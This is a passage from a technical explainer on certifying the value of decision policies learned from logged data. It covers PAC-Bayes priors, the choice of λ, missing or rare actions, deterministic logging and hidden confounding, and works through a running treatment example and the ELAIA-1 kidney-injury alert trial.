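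One valid way to use the data is to learn the prior on one part of the log and compute the bound on the rest. Suppose the analyst uses the first 5,000 records to choose a prior with probability 0.9 on B, and the other 5,000 contain 300 rewarded B records. The KL divergence for "always B" falls from 2.30 to ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. With λ = 1/√5,000, the certificate is 0.519, compared with 0.520 for the original prior on the full log, because the smaller KL divergence almost exactly offsets the loss of half the records.

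Splitting therefore helps only if the learned prior reduces the KL divergence enough. Here it would have helped if the original prior had given B a probability below about 9%. With a prior spread evenly over 1,000 rules, the certificate for B from the full log is only 0.474, or 0.499 with a better λ, so a learned prior that reached 0.519 would be a clear improvement. The gain can be larger for complex policies. The example in the previous section was a hypothetical policy that did as well as "always B" on the log but had a KL divergence of 50. Its certificate would be only 0.39 even with the best λ. If a prior learned from half the log reduced the divergence to 5, the certificate from the other half could be about 0.47.

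A misleading first half also does less harm when the analyst uses it to learn a prior than when they use it to choose a single policy. Even if it had led the analyst to give B a prior probability of only 1%, they could still have certified a lower bound of 0.455 on B's value using the second half.

In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of choosing the prior on simulated logs. In a problem with ten actions and no contexts, none beat a uniform prior, for which the KL divergence is already at most ln 10. In a problem with contexts, where each policy had 100 coefficients, a prior learned on part of the log gave both a better policy and a higher certificate than a standard normal prior. They then used half the log to learn a prior over the weights of a neural network and the other half to learn and certify the posterior. On one task,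 recognising handwritten digits, the learned policy had a value of 0.94 and a certificate of 0.91.

### Absolute continuity of rules and of actions

The KL divergence is infinite unless Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any set of rules with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. An analyst who gives "always B" no prior probability can never certify it, however well it does. Any two normal distributions with positive variances satisfy absolute continuity. In a continuous family, the condition fails when Q puts all its probability on finitely many rules.

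This condition applies to rules, unlike the absolute continuity in the first section, which required the logging policy to give non-zero probability to every action the new policy may take. Either condition can hold without the other. If the prior gives "always B" zero probability, the condition on rules fails even though the log contains 1,000 records of B. If the prior gives "always B" a probability of 0.1 but the logging policy never took B, the KL divergence is only 2.30, yet the log contains no information about B.

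Suppose the prior P reproduces the logging policy, as in the approach of Sakhi and colleagues (2023), and the KL divergence of Q from P is finite. If the new policy may take some action, the rules that pick it have positive probability under Q and therefore under P, so the logging policy may take that action too. The converse doesn't hold, because under the two-rule prior, a rule that gives B only to high-risk patients uses only actions that the logging policy may take, but its KL divergence from the prior is infinite.

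### Several priors, or several values of λ

An analyst who can't settle on one prior may list several beforehand and split δ among them. If one prior gives B a probability of 0.1, another gives it 0.9, and each gets half of δ, the second yields a lower bound of 0.535 for "always B" on the full log. Flynn and colleagues note that such a list is equivalent to a mixture of its priors, and a single prior that gives B a probability of 0.5 yields 0.536. So the improvement on 0.520 comes from favouring B more strongly in advance, not from the data. Lists are more useful for choosing technical settings such as the width of a normal prior.

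The analyst also has to fix λ before seeing the data, but can keep some choice by accepting a larger penalty. An exercise in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) fixes a grid of k values in advance and adds ln k to the penalty, which allows the analyst to use the best value in the grid.

The spacing of the grid affects the size of the penalty. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes both an evenly spaced grid and a geometric one. For the smoothing bound, an even grid of λ = 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 would have 10,000 values and add 9.21 to the penalty. A geometric grid, in which each value is e times the last, covers the same range with ten values and adds 2.30.

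| Choice of λ | "Always B", KL 2.30 | Similar policy, KL 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.520 | 0.04 |
| Geometric grid | 0.510 | 0.37 |
| Best in hindsight (not valid) | 0.526 | 0.39 |

The geometric grid gives a slightly worse bound than the fixed value when that value is good, and a much better one when it is bad. The even grid gives only 0.480 for "always B".

A grid of λ values may miss the best one, so it doesn't give a simple formula without λ. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) avoids this problem by dividing the possible outcomes, rather than the range of λ, into cells. Gouverneur and colleagues removed λ from their bounds in the same way.

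Flynn and colleagues were surprised to find that a fixed λ gave better certificates than either a grid or a λ chosen on part of the log. When the log was large enough for their Bernstein-type bound to be informative, the bound hardly changed for λ near the optimum, so a reasonable guess was almost as good as the best value. The second column of the table shows that a guess made for a much smaller KL divergence gives a noticeably worse bound.

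### Stable and private priors

A prior may depend on the whole log if no single record can influence it much. Such a prior reflects the distribution behind the data more than the accidents of one sample. Dziugaite and Roy make this precise with differential privacy, a concept from data protection. A randomised procedure is η-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^η. If an η-private procedure chooses the prior, the bound still holds once ln(1/δ) is replaced by

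ln(2/δ) + nη²/2 + η √( n ln(4/δ) / 2 )

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) presents this as a general recipe for converting bounds that need a fixed prior.

In the running example, letting the prior depend on the data adds much more to the penalty than the better prior removes. Suppose the analyst draws one of the two rules at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference between their estimates, and gives the drawn rule a prior probability of 0.9. Replacing one record can move an estimate by up to 10/10,000 = 0.001. For the draw to favour B by nine to one, the standard privacy calculation gives η = 0.044. This adds about 17 to the penalty, while the better prior removes only 2.2. If B is drawn, its certificate is 0.37. Even η = 0.01 would add 2.7, more than any prior on these two rules could remove for B.

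A private prior is more promising when the KL divergence is in the hundreds or thousands, as it can be for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy showed that their bounds can be informative where other bounds with distribution-dependent priors are not. They note that the best η is often far below 1, which is hard to achieve in practice, so they also allow priors that are only close to a private one. In Flynn and colleagues' tests on logged decisions, the extra penalty cancelled the benefit once η was large enough to make the prior informative.

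Another approach uses a prior that nobody can compute. *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (2018) centres a normal prior on the average output of the learning algorithm over all possible logs, and a normal posterior of the same width σ on its output for the actual log. If replacing one record moves the learned coefficients by at most β, the two centres are probably close together. With probability at least 1 − δ,

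KL(Q‖P) ≤ nβ² ( 1 + √( ln(1/δ) / 2 ) )² / (2σ²)

When β shrinks like 1/n, this limit goes to zero as the log grows. But β is hard to find. Flynn and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because they knew of no suitable algorithm with a known β for learning from logged decisions.

Flynn and colleagues tested a related idea from Lever and colleagues. The prior weights each rule by the exponential of γ times its unknown true value, and the posterior does the same with the estimated value. A formula then gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two. In the running example, γ has to be about 75 for the posterior to favour B as strongly as the best posterior did in the previous section. The bound is then 58, compared with an actual divergence of 2.26 from the simple two-rule prior. Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests, where the highest certificates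 came at values of γ too small to learn a good policy.

### Paying for a whole class

The older approach, which covers the family with a finite grid, applies the same penalty to every policy in the class. The covering number is the smallest number of points such a grid needs, and its logarithm replaces ln N in the union bound. For a policy with 100 coefficients, a grid with ten values per coefficient has 10^100 points and adds 230 to the penalty. For a policy that did as well on the log as "always B", the lower bound could then be no higher than 0.22 for any λ, even before allowing for the gaps between grid points. Flynn and colleagues expect such bounds to be vacuous for the neural networks they trained.

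The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension removes the need for a grid by limiting how many different ways the rules can assign actions to n contexts. For a family that chooses between two actions, it is the largest number d such that the rules can assign the actions to some d contexts in every possible combination. Such a family can produce at most about (en/d)^d different assignments on n contexts, so the penalty grows roughly as d ln(en/d). A threshold on a risk score has d = 1 and can split 10,000 patients in only 10,001 ways, so the penalty is ln 10,001, or about 9.2. The full proof compares the log with a hypothetical second log, which makes the penalty somewhat larger. The family that can give every visitor number its own action has no finite VC dimension, which is why memorising is dangerous. The Natarajan dimension extends the idea to more than two actions.

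Unlike a KL penalty, these measures charge a simple policy as much as the most complicated one in its class.

The family of policies may depend on the log if it varies only slightly from one log to another. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) considers all posteriors within a given KL divergence of a prior chosen from the data. Its bound requires that two logs differing in one record lead to similar sets of posteriors. The paper leaves the final calculation of the set's complexity to the reader, who must complete it before using the bound as a certificate.

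### When the recorded reward is too optimistic

Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, combine a fixed prior with a family of posteriors that depends on the data. Their method, PROWL, also accounts for the possibility that the recorded reward R overstates the reward R\* that people want. A hospital that cares about survival might record a laboratory value instead. They assume a known allowance U such that R\* is never below R − U, and they replace R with max(R − U, 0). A lower bound on a policy's value under this replacement reward is also a lower bound on its true value.

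In the running example, suppose each success under B might be worth only 0.9, while each success under A is worth 1. The estimate for "always B" then falls from 0.60 to 0.54, and its certificate from logarithmic smoothing falls from 0.520 to 0.465. An allowance can change the ranking of policies only if it affects them differently. If U depends only on the context and never exceeds R, every policy loses the same amount.

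PROWL also uses a model ν of the rewards to reduce noise. For each action a, it computes the score

ν_a(X) + 1{A = a} ( R̲ − ν_a(X) ) / π0(a | X)

where R̲ is the lower reward and 1{A = a} is 1 if the log shows action a and 0 otherwise. The average score is correct for any model ν, even a bad one, because the logging probabilities are known. Ishikawa and Tamano can therefore treat the model's parameters as part of θ, alongside the policy's. One prior covers both, one KL divergence charges for both, and the analyst can learn both from the full log.

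With logging probabilities of at least ε, their bound for a fixed t > 0 is

V\*(π_Q) ≥ V̂(π_Q) − (2/ε − 1) [ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (tn) + t/8 ]

Here V\* is the value in terms of R\*, V̂ is the average score, and t plays the role of λ. The scores can be negative, so logarithmic smoothing isn't available, and the bound depends on their full range, which is −9 to 10 in the running example. With U = 0, a reward model fixed at zero, and the best t in hindsight, the bound for "always B" is only 0.29. The method is better suited to trials that assign two treatments with equal probability, where the range is −1 to 2.

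A second version of the bound holds for every posterior and every value of its tuning parameter at once. It is slightly lower, and "always B" would get at most 0.17. But the analyst can fit any finite collection of posteriors to the log, compute the bound for each at several parameter values, and report the highest. Ishikawa and Tamano state this as a corollary, which requires every posterior in the collection to be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. The analyst needs no union bound over the collection, because this bound already covers every posterior the fitting could have produced.

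The allowance U, by contrast, must be learned from a separate sample, because learning it from the log would change the reward that the bound applies to. If U is valid with probability 0.95 and the bound holds with probability 0.95, both hold with probability at least 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

PROWL's theorem does not appear to cover its implementation. In the simulations, PROWL searches a finite library of rules, and some of these rules, as well as the reward models, are fitted to the same log. A continuous prior gives a finite library zero probability, so the theorem's condition on the posteriors fails, and a prior defined on the library would depend on the data. The computed bound, as the appendix describes it, is therefore not a certificate, though it may still be a sensible criterion for choosing a policy.

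The simulated policies still did well on separate test cases. In a simple setting, PROWL matched the best standard methods. In a harder one, where the recorded reward overstated the benefit of one treatment for vulnerable patients, it had the lowest or nearly the lowest regret at every sample size. Using the full log for both the reward model and the policy also gave lower regret than splitting the log between them, especially at moderate sample sizes in the harder setting. All these simulations gave PROWL a correct allowance U, which a real analyst would have to justify.

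### Alerts for acute kidney injury

Ishikawa and Tamano then applied PROWL to ELAIA-1, a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients with acute kidney injury to an electronic alert or usual care, with equal probability. The task was to learn which patients should trigger an alert. The reward had a weight of 0.60 for being alive after 14 days, 0.25 for avoiding dialysis and 0.15 for avoiding progression of the injury. Because people may disagree about these weights, the lower reward used the least favourable weights within 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 of these values, respectively. A patient who survived without dialysis but whose injury progressed has a reward of 0.85 and a lower reward of 0.80.

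They split the data 30 times, learning on 70% and testing on 30%. The averages on the test data were:

| Rule | Value under lower reward | Share without the trial's main adverse outcome | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0.905 | 0.797 | 0 |
| Always alert | 0.900 | 0.783 | 1 |
| Q-learning, lower reward | 0.904 | 0.794 | 0.50 |
| PROWL with U = 0 | 0.904 | 0.794 | 0.51 |
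| PROWL | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.50 |

Q-learning is a standard method that predicts the reward of each action and picks the action with the higher prediction. The first column, which the paper labels "certified value", contains estimates from test data, not 95% lower bounds. The rule that never alerts anyone did best. PROWL beat the other learned rules by about 0.001, with standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002 across overlapping splits, which is too little to show that it chooses better policies.

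The allowance changed which patients got alerts. Among the highest-risk patients at the two non-teaching hospitals, where alerts appeared to do harm, PROWL recommended alerts for about 30%, compared with 35% for Q-learning on the same lower reward. As the permitted range of weights widened, PROWL issued fewer alerts, and the share of patients without the main adverse outcome stayed about the same.

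These results are for a deterministic rule based on the posterior mean, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound covers the randomised policy. The two can have very different values, as the dosing example in the previous section showed, but here they performed almost identically on the test data. So did the rule with the highest posterior probability, which the simulations had used. Ishikawa and Tamano list bounding the difference between the randomised policy and a deterministic rule derived from it as an open problem.

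## What if the logging policy rarely or never took an action?

In the running example, the logging policy chose B one time in ten. Many real logs contain much rarer actions or miss some actions altogether. Theorems about such logs often treat three separate requirements as one. Absolute continuity makes the inverse propensity estimate unbiased. A small second moment of the weights keeps the lower bound close to the estimate. Positivity caps the weights, and many proofs assume it because their inequalities depend on the largest possible weight.

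Suppose each case has a risk score u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the logging policy chooses B with probability √u. This probability gets arbitrarily close to zero, so positivity fails and the weights have no maximum. But the second moment of the weights for "always B" is the average of 1/√u, which is only 2. With 10,000 records and a suitable λ, logarithmic smoothing will typically give a lower bound within about 0.035 of the estimate. If the logging probability is u instead of √u, the second moment is infinite, but the estimate is still unbiased because every case had some chance of getting B.

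Jiang and Xie likewise require finite weights for unbiasedness and weights below a known cap for concentration. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does not require a cap, because a small group with tiny logging probabilities can inflate it, as in the earlier example with an unseen weight of 1,000. The paper's intervals depend on the observed variance and can shrink to zero width even if the weights are unbounded. Each individual weight must still be finite, so the paper still assumes absolute continuity.

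### Unseen actions count as worth zero

A lower bound on value doesn't need even absolute continuity, provided no reward is negative. Thomas and colleagues assume it in the body of their paper for simplicity, but say there that their bound holds without it and prove this in the appendix. In the notation used here, the average of weight times reward covers only the actions that the logging policy could take:

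E[wR] = V(π) − E[ Σ π(a | X) r(X, a) ], where the sum is over actions with π0(a | X) = 0

The subtracted term is the reward the new policy would earn from actions the logging policy never takes. If rewards are nonnegative, this term is too, so E[wR] is at most V(π). Any valid lower bound on E[wR] is therefore also a lower bound on V(π). The proof of logarithmic smoothing needed only this inequality.

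Suppose the logging policy never took a third action, C, and a new policy takes B and C half the time each. The weight of a B record is 0.5/0.1 = 5. With 600 rewarded B records, the estimate is 600 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.30. If B's true success rate is 0.60, the new policy's true value is 0.30 plus half of C's success rate, so it lies between 0.30 and 0.80. As the log grows, the estimate converges to 0.30, the bottom of that range. Logarithmic smoothing with λ = 0.01 gives a certificate of 0.263, which is valid whatever C's success rate is.

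The average weight can reveal the gap. Thomas proves that its expected value is 1 under absolute continuity and at most 1 without it. Here the average is 0.5, because the policy gives only half its probability to actions in the log. An average below 1 can also occur without a gap, because a log may have missed a few rare records with very large weights. An analyst who knows both policies can compare their probabilities directly.

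### Recoding the rewards

The argument depends on zero being the worst possible reward. Suppose an analyst subtracts 1 from every reward, so that a success counts as 0 and a failure as −1, and adds 1 back at the end. The 400 failed B records each have a weight of 5, so the weighted average is −0.20, and adding 1 gives 0.80.

Shifting the rewards is harmless when the weights average 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward then lowers the expected estimate by 1. With an average weight of 0.5, it lowers the estimate by only 0.5, so adding 1 back leaves it 0.5 too high. The recoded method treats C as if it always succeeded. If C never succeeds, the true value is 0.30, but the empirical Bernstein bound on the recoded data is 0.769. More data would bring this invalid lower bound closer to 0.80.

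Recoding does even worse with "always C". Every weight is zero, so the recoded estimate is 1.00 with no variance. An optimiser maximising this estimate would choose C, the one action that nobody has tried. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) derives the bias from unsupported actions and concludes that it can drastically mislead learning. With non-negative rewards, the optimiser avoids C instead. It may miss an excellent policy as a result, but the certificate remains valid.

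The same problem arises when the log records outcomes for which lower numbers are better, such as a hospital's count of complications. Reweighting those counts would give an untried treatment an estimate of zero complications, the best possible outcome, so the analyst should first convert them to rewards whose lowest possible value is zero.

Self-normalisation fails for a different reason, which is that it treats C as exactly as good as B. For the policy that splits its choices between B and C, dividing by the sum of the weights gives 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.60. Thomas gives a counterexample in which the new policy chooses with equal probability between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1, but the logging policy always takes the action worth 1. The true value is 0.5, but the self-normalised estimate is 1, however large the log. He recommends avoiding self-normalised estimates for lower bounds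 whenever absolute continuity is in doubt.

### What a reward model adds

Doubly robust estimates start from a model's predicted rewards and use the weighted records to correct them. Let m_B and m_C be the predicted success rates. For the policy that splits its choices between B and C, the estimate is

0.5 m_B + 0.5 m_C + 0.5 (0.60 − m_B) = 0.30 + 0.5 m_C

The B records correct any error in m_B, but nothing corrects m_C, so half of its error remains in the estimate. The doubly robust estimate therefore doesn't tolerate a bad model for C, even though correct logging probabilities would normally make up for one.

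The other estimates fit the same formula, with a hidden guess in place of m_C:

| Method | Success rate assumed for C | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity, rewards 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Self-normalised | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Doubly robust, with m_C = 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Inverse propensity, rewards −1 and 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Only the guess of zero is certain not to be too high. A model may come much closer to the truth, but a certificate based on it requires a limit on how far m_C could be off, and the log contains no outcomes under C from which to derive one. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* includes a term for this error in its doubly robust bound, but an analyst can't compute the term because it depends on the true reward distribution under the missing actions. The analyst can safely replace it with the share of records in which the logging policy could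 not have taken the new policy's action, but this gives up the advantage of a good model.

### The price of rarity

An action that the log contains only a few times causes no bias, but it makes the bound wide. Suppose the logging policy had chosen B in only 1% of decisions, with the same success rate. The log would have 100 B records, 60 of them rewarded, each with a weight of 100. The estimate for "always B" would still be 0.60, but the lower bounds would fall sharply:

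| Logging probability of B | B records | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.62 | 0.304 | 0.427 |
| 0.1% | 10 | −11.6 | −0.93 | 0.116 |

The last column uses λ values of 0.01, 0.00316 and 0.001, each chosen to suit its row. If the analyst derived λ from the two policies alone, without looking at the rewards, the middle figure in that column would be 0.414 instead of 0.427.

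Hoeffding's allowance rises tenfold from row to row, and the main penalty in the other two methods rises about threefold. Even so, no method in the table gives a lower bound above 0.51 for B when its logging probability is 1%. That would take roughly 40,000 records at this success rate, compared with about 4,000 at a logging probability of 10%. Either log would contain around 400 records of B, and this number essentially determines the width of the bound.

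### Covering only the best policy

Learning a policy seems to require a log with much broader coverage than evaluating one does. To evaluate one policy without bias, the log only has to cover the actions that policy takes. Comparing every possible policy appears to require a log that covers every action in every context, and much of the older theory assumed a positive lower bound on all the logging probabilities.

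Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, showed that pessimistic selection needs a floor only for the best policy in the class. They consider deterministic policies and known logging probabilities. Their condition is that, in almost every context x,

π0(π\*(x) | x) ≥ C\*

where π\*(x) is the action that the best policy takes there and C\* is positive. With K actions and a policy class of Natarajan dimension d, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

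V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2c √( d ln(nK²) / (C\* n) ) × ln(2/δ)^(3/2)

for a constant c of at least 10√2. Earlier guarantees had the smallest logging probability of any action in place of C\*. If the best policy's actions have logging probabilities of at least 0.1 and some bad action has a probability of 0.001, the bound's dependence on coverage improves by a factor of ten.

The proof builds on the earlier argument for pessimistic selection, so a similar guarantee holds relative to any other well-covered policy. Jin and colleagues also extend the result to logs from algorithms that keep adjusting their choices. If the logging probability of the best action falls no faster than t^(−κ) after t decisions, for some κ below 1, the shortfall shrinks at a rate of about √(d / n^(1−κ)). This holds even if the probabilities of bad actions fall much faster.

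The rate in n and C\* is the best possible, apart from logarithms. For a large enough log, Jin and colleagues show that every learning method has an expected shortfall of at least 0.12 √( d / (C\* n) ) on some problem that meets their condition. They describe pessimism as the "best effort" for a given log. Gabbianelli and colleagues are more cautious, citing a proof that greedy and even optimistic methods are also minimax optimal in the simplest problems, which have no contexts, so this kind of optimality isn't unique to pessimism.

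A good rate also doesn't guarantee a useful lower bound. For a choice between "always A" and "always B", the theorem of Jin and colleagues requires subtracting about 57 × 0.032 = 1.8 from the estimate for B. This gives a lower bound of −1.2, and raising it above 0.51 would take about 5.6 million records. In practice, they suggest choosing the multiplier (here 57) by cross-validation. This may pick better policies, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies if the multiplier is smaller.

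Gabbianelli and colleagues require no floor. Their PAC-Bayes regret bound, given earlier, has a version for choosing the policy with the highest implicit-exploration estimate among N policies, with ln N in place of the KL divergence. Its coverage term is again 2γ C_γ(π\*). The smoothed coverage ratio C_γ(π\*) averages the reward divided by the logging probability plus γ. With γ = √( ln(2N/δ)/n ), the shortfall is at most (2C_γ(π\*) + 1) √( ln(2N/δ)/n ). If "always B" is the better of the two policies and is worth 0.60, this bound is 0.23, while the corresponding guarantee from Jin and colleagues exceeds 1.

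Because the coverage ratio is an average over contexts, a few badly covered contexts do little harm. In the risk-score example from the start of this section, where B is logged with probability u, the second moment of the weights is infinite and no positive C\* exists, but the smoothed coverage ratio for "always B" is at most ln(1 + 1/γ), or about 3.9 for γ = 0.02. Gabbianelli and colleagues criticise the result of Jin and colleagues for becoming vacuous if the logging probability of the best action is zero in a single context. This criticism is fair when the probability is exactly zero, but when it is merely small in a rare context, the original theorem can be much better than the simplified version with C\*, because its penalty also averages over the log.

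The guarantee holds without such a condition, but it isn't always informative. If π\* is the policy that splits its choices between B and C, rewards from C are divided by γ alone, so the term 2γ C_γ(π\*) contains the full success rate of C, however large the log. This is twice what C contributes to the policy's value, so if C is good, the theorem guarantees almost nothing relative to this policy. It is still informative relative to "always B".

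*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds the share of uninformative records to a policy's error allowance. Jin and colleagues instead assign an estimate of minus infinity to any policy whose action had zero logging probability in even one recorded context. This would rule out a policy that chooses C for one patient in 1,000 and B for everyone else, which is excessive because C can affect the policy's value by at most 0.001. The 2026 paper would add only about 0.001 to that policy's error allowance. It obtains the same rate of about √( d / (C\* n) ) when the best policy is covered, and still gives a guarantee when no policy is.

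The paper's method also fills in the missing rewards, by default with the worst possible value. For a lower bound on the average reward, the missing records therefore lower the bound twice, once through the estimate and again through the allowance. The second reduction occurs because the paper uses two-sided inequalities.

### Deterministic logging policies

Some logging policies involve no randomness. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) explains that online ad auctions show the highest bidder's advertisement with probability one and all others with probability zero. For business or performance reasons, companies often can't randomise. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms also involve no randomness, since the past fully determines the action they choose, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude them as logging policies.

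Suppose the logging policy in the example had given B to every patient with a risk score above 0.9 and A to everyone else. The log could contain the same counts as before, with 600 successes among 1,000 B records and 4,500 among 9,000 A records. But each logged action would have had probability 1, so each B record would have a weight of 1 instead of 10 when evaluating "always B". The estimate would be 600 / 10,000 = 0.06. The true value could be as high as 0.96, because the log contains no outcome under B for nine patients in ten. An analyst who used B's overall frequency of 0.1 as its logging probability would get 0.60 again, but that is the success rate for high-risk patients only.

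The log contains useful comparisons near the threshold of 0.9. Patients with scores of 0.89 and 0.91 are probably similar, yet they received different treatments. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses comparisons like this, where the logging policy takes both actions among nearby contexts. They can show how A and B compare around a score of 0.9, but they provide little information about a patient with a score of 0.2.

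Going further requires an assumption about how outcomes vary. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes that the average reward can't change too quickly as the context changes, and reports a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. Suppose B's success rate is 0.60 at every score above 0.9, and can change by at most L for each unit of risk score below that. Ignoring sampling error, the possible values of "always B" are:

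| Assumption about B below a score of 0.9 | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate between 0 and 1 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| L = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| L = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The top row uses only the limits on the reward, an approach that the paper traces to Charles Manski. Concluding that B beats 0.51 requires assuming that L is below about 0.22. More records wouldn't test this assumption, because the logging policy never gives B to low-risk patients. A certificate based on it is conditional on L, so anyone relying on the certificate needs a reason from outside the log to believe the chosen value.

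Other methods use other sources of information. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness of users' clicks on ranked lists, which remains even if the ranking is fixed. It also describes work that borrows logs from other domains, such as other hospitals or countries. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) tries to handle deterministic logging and entirely new actions, which it says pessimistic methods don't aim to address. Logs from another hospital can help with C if that hospital has tried it, but only under some assumption about how the two hospitals' patients are related.

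### Logging the missing action

The most direct remedy is to try the action occasionally. Suppose the logging policy had taken C instead of A in 1% of its decisions, and C had succeeded 60% of the time. For the policy that splits its choices between B and C, each C record would have a weight of 50. With λ = 0.006, the certificate would rise from 0.263 to 0.509. Even if C had always failed, the trial would have led to only about 50 fewer successes in 10,000 decisions.

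Jiang and Xie note that operators of such systems often add a small amount of uniformly random exploration for this reason. How much to add depends on which policies they expect to evaluate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that if the future policy is completely unknown, only a logging policy that can take every action guarantees coverage, and choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case squared error. But uniform logging shows users many items they don't want, and with 1,000 possible items, every record that matches a deterministic new policy gets a weight of 1,000. Uniform logging is no longer the best choice once the designer has some idea of the rewards.

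## What if the logs hide why actions were taken, or the logging probabilities are unknown?

An analyst who knows both policies can check whether an action is rare or missing in the log, but the log does not show whether an action was taken for a hidden reason.

Suppose half the people in the running example have a trait that the log does not record. B succeeds with probability 0.7 for people with the trait and 0.3 for the rest, so "always B" is worth 0.50. A succeeds with probability 0.5 for everyone. The staff who made the logged decisions could see the trait and gave B with probability 0.15 to people who had it and 0.05 to people who didn't.

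| Group | Decisions | B records | Successes under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 5,000 | 750 | 525 |
| Without the trait | 5,000 | 250 | 75 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

The totals are the same as in the original log, with B in a tenth of the records, so the estimate is still 0.60 and logarithmic smoothing still gives a lower bound of 0.543. But this certificate is now false, because the logging policy gave B mostly to the people it helps. Deploying "always B" would lower the average reward from 0.51 to 0.50.

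The error comes from the derivation of the weighting identity, which treats the average recorded reward of action a in context x as r(x, a), the average reward if everyone in that context got a. The two are equal under unconfoundedness, which fails in the example, where the recorded average for B is 0.60 and r(x, B) is 0.50. In general, the weighted mean is too high by the covariance between a person's chance of getting B and B's success rate for that person, divided by B's overall logging probability. Here that is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10.

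A concentration inequality can't fix this, because it only limits how far the sample average strays from the weighted mean. In the proof of logarithmic smoothing, each factor (1 + λX)/(1 + λV) had an expectation of at most 1. With the hidden trait, the expectation is about 1.001, and the product of 10,000 factors has an expectation of about 21,000, so Markov's inequality no longer gives a useful bound. About 97% of logs of this size would produce a certificate above 0.50. More data makes the problem worse, since a million records with λ = 0.001 would give a certificate of about 0.594. Hoeffding's bound of 0.478 is true here only because it is loose, and it would rise to 0.588 with a million records.

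No test on the log can detect the problem, because the log would look the same if B succeeded 60% of the time for everyone. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call unconfoundedness "fundamentally unverifiable" for this reason. They describe an observational study that suggested hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, the hormone arm had to stop early because the rate of heart disease was dangerously high.

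### When the assumption holds by design

Unconfoundedness holds when actions are assigned at random, and also when an automated system chooses them and all its inputs appear in the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) gives online recommendation as an example of such a system.

If the system used an input that the log lacks, a valid bound is still possible if the log stores the probability with which the system drew each action. If each B record in the example included its own probability, 0.15 or 0.05, the weights would be 6.67 and 20. The estimate would be (525 × 6.67 + 75 × 20) / 10,000 = 0.50, even though the trait is missing from the log, and logarithmic smoothing would give a valid lower bound of 0.447.

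Human overrides break this protection because the stored probability no longer describes the action the person received. Trials have the same weakness when people don't follow their assignment. The American Job Training Partnership Act study randomly assigned eligibility for training, but *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 23% of people did not comply. Of the 6,133 eligible people, 2,118 did not take part, perhaps because they were less motivated or had children to care for. The random assignment still supports a certificate for a rule about who is offered training, but not for a rule about who receives it.

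Missing fields can also limit what a sound trial can evaluate. Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024) point out in *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability* that American hospitals did not routinely record race before 2010. Older trial data therefore can't be used to evaluate a treatment rule that depends on race, however many patients took part.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

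An analyst who can't rule out hidden causes can limit their strength by assumption. The usual tool is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Write u for the hidden causes and define the odds of an action as its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. The model assumes that, for some factor Γ ≥ 1,

1/Γ ≤ (odds of a given x and u) / (odds of a given x alone) ≤ Γ

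Setting Γ = 1 gives unconfoundedness. In the example, the odds of B are 1 to 9 overall, 3 to 17 for people with the trait and 1 to 19 for the rest. The odds for people with the trait are therefore 1.59 times the overall odds, and the odds for the rest are the overall odds divided by 2.11, so the assumption holds if Γ is at least 2.11.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) gives an equivalent reading that makes the worst case easy to derive. The results B would have had among the people who got A must match its recorded results, up to a reweighting by factors between 1/Γ and Γ. B's recorded results are 60% successes and 40% failures. Among the people who got A, its success rate s therefore can't be below 0.60/Γ, and its failure rate can't be above 0.40Γ. This gives

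V(always B) = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × s, where s ≥ max( 0.60/Γ, 1 − 0.40Γ )

At Γ = 1.25, the limit on failures is the stricter one. It gives s ≥ 0.50, so the value is at least 0.51. At Γ = 2.11, the limit on successes gives s ≥ 0.284 and a value of at least 0.32. Ignoring sampling error, the possible values are:

| Γ | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
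| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
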